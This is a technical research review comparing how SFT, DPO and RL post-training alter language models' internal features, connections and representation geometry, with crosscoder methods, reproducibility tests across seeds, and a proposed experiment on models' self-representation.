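Current evidence suggests that RL is more likely to teach a model to act on an existing error signal than to create one. Pretrained models can already judge whether many of their answers are correct, and truth probes on OLMo 3 performed no better after RL than after SFT. To test this directly, researchers could have each OLMo 3 checkpoint answer the same questions, then train a probe on its activations to predict its mistakes. Because later checkpoints make fewer mistakes, the comparison should use questions on which all checkpoints have similar success rates. Training copies of one checkpoint separately with SFT, DPO and GRPO, then running the same test on each, would separate the effect of the objective from that of earlier training stages.

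The table below shows the changes measured in the controlled comparisons. The confidence results are for Qwen3 4B Instruct, from Xie and colleagues, and the correction results are for Gemini 1.5 Flash, from Kumar and colleagues. An empty cell means that no controlled comparison exists.

| Objective | Activity that predicts the model's own errors | Expressed confidence | Correction without being told that an answer is wrong |
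|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | | AUROC +0.073; calibration error −0.129 | +1.8 points on the second attempt |
| DPO | | AUROC −0.021; calibration error −0.046 | |
| RL | | AUROC +0.003; calibration error −0.028 | +4.4 points on the second attempt |

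## What comparisons of model internals show about each objective

Researchers have compared how the objectives change a model's internals as a whole, an approach called model diffing. Most of these studies used maths problems, tool use or ordinary web text, so they provide only indirect evidence about self-representation. But they show how much each objective changes a model, and one study found features that concern the model itself.

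### How a crosscoder compares two models

Dictionaries trained separately on two models have no matching entries, so researchers can't compare them feature by feature. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both. The two models read the same text, and researchers record the residual stream at one layer of each. For every token, an encoder converts the two activation vectors into a single list of feature activities, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds each model's activations from that list. If $f_j(x)$ is the activity of feature $j$ on text $x$,

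$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The activity is the same for both models, but each feature has a separate decoder vector $d_j$ for each. A feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations needs two long vectors. If it helps only with the chat model, its base vector can shrink to nothing. The relative norm compares the two lengths:

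$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify each feature with a value that compares the lengths of its chat and base vectors. They call a feature shared if the value is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it is above 0.9 and base-only if it is below 0.1. Two vectors of length 2 give 0.5, while a chat vector of length 2 and a base vector of length 0.1 give 0.975.

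### False chat-only features

Early crosscoders limited the number of active features by adding a penalty of $\lambda f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ for each feature. This penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, and its true contribution has length 2 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. For each model, the decoder length $d$ that minimises $(a-d)^2+\lambda d$, where $a$ is the true length, is $a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.8$, the chat vector has length 1.6 and the base vector has length zero. The relative norm is then 1, although the base model uses the feature too. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

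The penalty also does not discourage splitting a shared concept into two features. It is exactly the same for a single shared feature as for a chat-only and a base-only feature that are always active together. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose decoder vectors pointed in the same direction, and call the problem latent decoupling.

To detect both artefacts, they measured how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They found the multiplier $\beta^{\text{base}}$ that best fits the feature's chat vector to those activations,

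$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2,$$

and divided it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from a crosscoder with the length penalty failed this test. The artefacts also appeared in models that other groups had trained with RL.

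A different training method, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps only the most active features in each batch and does not penalise length, so it does not push useful base vectors to zero. It also discourages splitting one concept into two features, because each feature takes up one of the limited places.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the chat-specific features affect behaviour. They added these features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by relative norm. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6% for the bottom half. Over whole answers, however, the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least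 as much of the difference between the models as the activity it captured.

### Chat-specific features about the model

One chat-only feature activates on questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, especially when the questions are about Gemma. Its activity reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Other chat-only features concern the limits of the model's knowledge, false statements by the user, and refusal. The refusal features are quite specific. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another activates on remarks that stereotype a group of people, but not on a question about building a bomb.

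The feature that activates on personal questions is evidence that post-training gave Gemma a distinct response to questions about the Assistant. It is not evidence of self-monitoring, because the words of the question are enough to activate it. It might help the model answer in character, which would make it a candidate persona feature, but showing that would require steering with this feature alone.

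The comparison can't show which objective produced these features, because it uses only the models from before and after Google's post-training. It also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text, which Minder and colleagues list among the method's limitations. They studied only the middle layer of small models.

### SFT and RL from the same base model

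In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B base models on the same maths data with either SFT or RL, then trained a crosscoder on each resulting model and its base. Under both objectives, the trained model shared most features with its base. After SFT, many features were almost exclusive to the trained model and some were almost exclusive to the base, while RL left few of either kind. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together showed the same pattern, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were similar.

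Learning less maths does not explain the smaller change under RL. On one maths benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and to 71.4% with RL. On a test of common-sense questions, it fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with SFT but only to 76.1% with RL. However, SFT trained the model to imitate a teacher's complete reasoning, while RL rewarded the model's own attempts based on their final answers. This comparison therefore also doesn't separate the effect of contrasting better and worse answers from the effect of who wrote them.

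Shi and colleagues' crosscoders also used the length penalty that produced Minder and colleagues' false chat-only features. The penalty was the same for both objectives, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them. But it could have made features that SFT only strengthened look exclusive to the SFT model. Applying Minder and colleagues' test to these features would show how many are actually exclusive.

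The features also seemed to develop differently over time. Shi and colleagues listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model at five points in training. Many of the same features stayed on the list throughout SFT, while the RL lists barely overlapped until late in training. This difference might partly be noise. RL produced few strongly specific features, so small measurement errors could easily change which 50 ranked highest. The comparison also relies on a separate crosscoder for each point, and Shi and colleagues warn that separately trained crosscoders may learn different features.

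They then looked for features that help RL-trained models on subjects outside mathematics. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and found 50 features in Qwen3 4B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B that RL had strengthened across all five of their general benchmarks. Turning these features off made the RL models miss 14 to 46% of the questions, and turning them up made the base models answer 13 to 56% correctly. This suggests that RL strengthened abilities the base model already had. But the selection of questions makes the effects look larger. Since the RL models started at 100% on these questions and the base models at 0%, any change could only lower the RL models' scores and raise the base models'. Repeating the test with random features of equal strength would show how much of the effect comes from this selection.

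A study of attention heads found a similar result with a different method. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on science questions using SFT and RL, then searched the original and both trained models for the heads that control their answers. They found 297 such heads out of about 576 in the original model. The RL model's set included about 68% of those 297 heads and the SFT model's set about 52%, but random sets of the same sizes would include about 51% and 46%, respectively. The researchers also describe running RL on the SFT model, not on the original. If so, RL restored some of the original circuit after SFT had disrupted it, rather than preserving it.

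### Differences between repeated runs

All these comparisons assume that a second training run would produce much the same change. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, tested this assumption by repeating each recipe with different random seeds. They trained Qwen3 1.7B to call software functions, then had every version read 500 passages of general text. Using one dictionary of features trained on the base model, they recorded which features at layer 14 tended to be active together with which features at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest connections. If $E(M)$ is this set for model $M$, the distance between two models is

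$$D(M,M')=1-\frac{|E(M)\cap E(M')|}{|E(M)\cup E(M')|}.$$

A trained model counts as clearly changed if it differs more from the base model than any two runs of its training recipe differ from each other.

| Recipe | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from the base | Runs clearly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
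| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT passed clearly, and did so again in all four runs on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO was borderline, and more training did not consistently raise or lower its result. GRPO did not pass, although it improved the model's accuracy on the task.

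A small number of runs provides only weak statistical evidence, however large the effect. If training made no difference beyond ordinary variation, the base model would be like one more run. With $k$ runs, any of the $k+1$ models could then be the odd one out, and the chance that it is the base is at most $1/(k+1)$, or one in five with four runs. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, and all of them passed, which lowers the limit to one in 21.

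GRPO could have changed the model consistently and still produced this result. Suppose each run combines a change of size $s$ that all runs share with a random change of size $r$, and that all these changes are perpendicular. The squared distance is then $s^2+r^2$ from the base to a run and $2r^2$ between two runs. A run is further from the base than from another run only if $s$ is greater than $r$, so GRPO could fail the test even if its consistent change were almost as large as its random variation. The GRPO runs were also at least as far from the base as the DPO runs, but they varied more among themselves, perhaps because they differed in length and one used a different reward.

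Distances from the base model did not overlap between the four SFT runs and four DPO runs of 29 steps. If the recipes had the same effect, the chance of this would be one in 35. But DPO used a learning rate ten times lower, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

Chen and colleagues also measured the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B. The share of strong connections that each stage had in common with the previous one was 0.669 for SFT, 0.796 for DPO, 0.906 for GRPO and 0.958 for PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older RL algorithm). The two RL models, both trained from the DPO checkpoint, shared 0.903 with each other. By this measure, each RL model was at least as similar to the DPO checkpoint as to the other RL model. There was only one checkpoint per stage, so this is a consistency check.

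### Effective dimension and the strength of connections

Other measures don't rely on a dictionary. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations make use of. They took the final-layer activation at the last token of many texts and calculated the share $p_i$ of the total variance along each independent direction. The effective dimension is

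$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective dimension is 4 if variance is spread evenly over four directions, and about 2.6 if one direction has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each. Across the stages of Tülu 3.1 8B, the effective dimension rose during SFT, rose further during DPO and fell during RLVR.

Li and colleagues attribute the rise in effective dimension under DPO to its contrastive loss. This loss has the same structure as those used to train image models to distinguish matching pairs from non-matching ones, which also increase effective dimension. But SFT raised it too, without contrasting answers, so the rise is not unique to contrastive losses. The fall in effective dimension during RLVR coincided with less varied answers. On a set of maths problems, the RL model did better than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256.

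Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, examined the connections between components instead. For an earlier component's output $O$ and a later component's input $H$, they estimated how much removing the connection would change the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx-\langle\nabla_H\mathcal{L},\,O\rangle.$$

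They applied this to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair being a supervised model and a version of it trained further with RL or DPO. The table shows results for three of the pairs on school-level maths problems. Entropy is higher when connection strengths are more varied, and kurtosis is higher when a few extreme connections dominate.

| Models and training | Average strength (×10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
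|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral, PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

RL made connections stronger on average and more varied, with a few exceptions when the researchers used only the start of each answer. DPO left average strength almost unchanged, had an inconsistent effect on entropy, and reduced kurtosis. The study included only one DPO pair, from a different model family than the PPO pairs and the DeepSeek-Math pair, so model family may explain part of the difference between DPO and RL. Each model also processed its own answers, so the text changed along with the training.

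Li and colleagues found that RL narrows a model's activations, while Zhang and colleagues found that RL makes its connections more varied. These findings can both be true, because a model could use more of its internal connections to solve a problem and still end up with a smaller range of final activations.

### How easily OLMo 3 can be steered

Only one of these studies tested OLMo 3 at each stage of post-training. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trained a small adapter to push a model towards honesty in one setting and dishonesty in the other, then tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas. The score, out of 100, rises when answers change in the intended direction and falls when they change in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions. The OLMo 3 7B base model scored 0. The Instruct line scored 1.8 after SFT, 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 after RL, and the Think line scored 4.2, 1.2 and 6.4 at the same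 stages.

Clark suggests that safety training in the Instruct line blocks attempts to change the model's character, whereas training on reasoning leaves it more flexible. If the pattern is real, RL had opposite effects in the two lines, which would suggest that the data is the cause. But all these scores are low, and Clark reports a typical standard deviation of 5 to 7 points between random seeds, so the differences between stages could easily be noise. A low score could also mean that the adapter trained badly, not that the model lacks a representation of honesty.

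### Where the measures agree

Several measures suggest that RL changes a model less than SFT does. RL produced fewer model-specific features, retained more of the original attention heads and altered fewer of Tülu 3's strong connections. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026), a geometric study, also found that GRPO on maths problems left most of 18 mathematical concepts close to their original positions in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The study had no SFT model for comparison, and accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 53.6%, so there may have been little change to find.

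This agreement is reasonable evidence about how features and connections change in small models, but the objective itself may not cause those changes. For example, OLMo 3's SFT used a much higher learning rate than its DPO and RL, and larger updates would move a model further under any loss.

DPO doesn't consistently resemble either SFT or RL. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DPO changed the model about as much as GRPO did, and much less than SFT did. In Tülu 3.1, DPO and SFT raised effective dimension, while RL lowered it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, DPO reduced the dominance of a few connections, as RL did, but did not make connections stronger. According to the survey of earlier work in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), SFT and DPO both improve a model's use of context largely by reusing its existing mechanisms. The survey also describes a case in which DPO bypassed a pretrained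 ability without removing it.

Zhang and colleagues think DPO and RL differ because of who writes the answers. In RL, the model samples many answers of its own, which may activate little-used connections, while DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. When they changed the sampling temperature during RL, the internal measures changed as they expected, which is evidence that the variety of the samples matters. This does not test the effect of authorship, because the model wrote all of the samples at every temperature. Their DPO model had also gone through several rounds of training, and DPO can use new pairs in each round, so its data may not have been entirely off-policy.

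If the main cause were who wrote the training answers, SFT and DPO on other models' text should change a model's internals in similar ways, and RL should change them differently. The effective dimension results roughly fit this prediction, although some of Tülu's preference data was on-policy. The size of the change doesn't fit, because DPO changed Qwen3 1.7B much less than SFT did. None of these studies varied only who wrote the answers while keeping the loss fixed, so the question remains open.

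### What maths and web text can miss

A large internal change need not involve self-representation. Chen and colleagues' SFT models lost some connections that the base and GRPO models all kept, and 63% of the weight of those lost connections led to a single feature for numbers, white space and markup. This is the most reproducible change in any of these studies, and it seems unrelated to the model's own states.

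A small change can also have a large effect on self-reports. For example, Macar and colleagues greatly raised Gemma's detection rate with a single bias vector. Measures that average over thousands of features or connections might barely reflect such a change, so RL's small overall effect is weak evidence that it leaves self-monitoring unchanged.

The text used to compare models also affects what the comparison finds. About 40% of Minder and colleagues' chat-only features were most active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the Assistant's. Copying the chat model's activations into the base model only at these markers brought the base model's predictions as close to the chat model's as the top half of the chat-specific features had. General web text contains no such markers. In OLMo 3, SFT lowered entropy on the model's own text only in the Assistant's turn, so a study that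 used web text alone would miss this effect.

Relative norms show whether a feature is present in both models, but not whether it responds to the same things in each. Gemma's gate features, for example, may exist before post-training and only later respond strongly to injections. A crosscoder could correctly label such a feature as shared without detecting the change in how it responds.

### A comparison designed for self-representation

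A better study would start several training runs from one checkpoint, such as the OLMo 3.1 32B SFT model, and separately vary whether the objective contrasts answers and whether the model wrote them. It would include SFT and DPO on other models' answers, SFT and DPO on the model's own samples, and GRPO. All runs would use the same prompts and reach a similar benchmark score, so that the amount of learning does not differ too much. Each recipe would need at least four seeds. DPO with shuffled pairs would show how much of any change comes from further training alone.

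Every model would then go through matched pairs of conditions that differ in one fact about the model itself. A concept is injected or not, with the same prompt. The preceding answer is the model's own or another model's, with both equally predictable. The model's answer is right or wrong, on questions of equal difficulty. For feature $j$ in model $M$, with $z_j$ its activity in that model, the response to one of these facts is

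$$s_j(M)=\mathbb{E}[z_j\mid\text{fact true}]-\mathbb{E}[z_j\mid\text{fact false}].$$

The effect of a recipe is the change in $s_j$ from the starting checkpoint, which researchers should compare with the variation between seeds. A dictionary trained on the starting checkpoint would let them follow existing features across all the models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder could find new ones. Researchers would still need to check that turning off the most responsive features changes reports about the model but not answers to unrelated questions asked with equal confidence.

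If contrasting better and worse answers creates self-monitoring, DPO and GRPO should both strengthen the response to injections, whoever wrote the answers. If models learn to recognise their own output by training on it, every recipe that uses the model's own answers, including SFT, should strengthen the response to its own text. If the content of the data matters most, changing the prompts and the rewarded behaviour should have a larger effect than changing the loss. If DPO only teaches the model to answer "no" by default, its reports should become more accurate while its internal response to injections stays the same.
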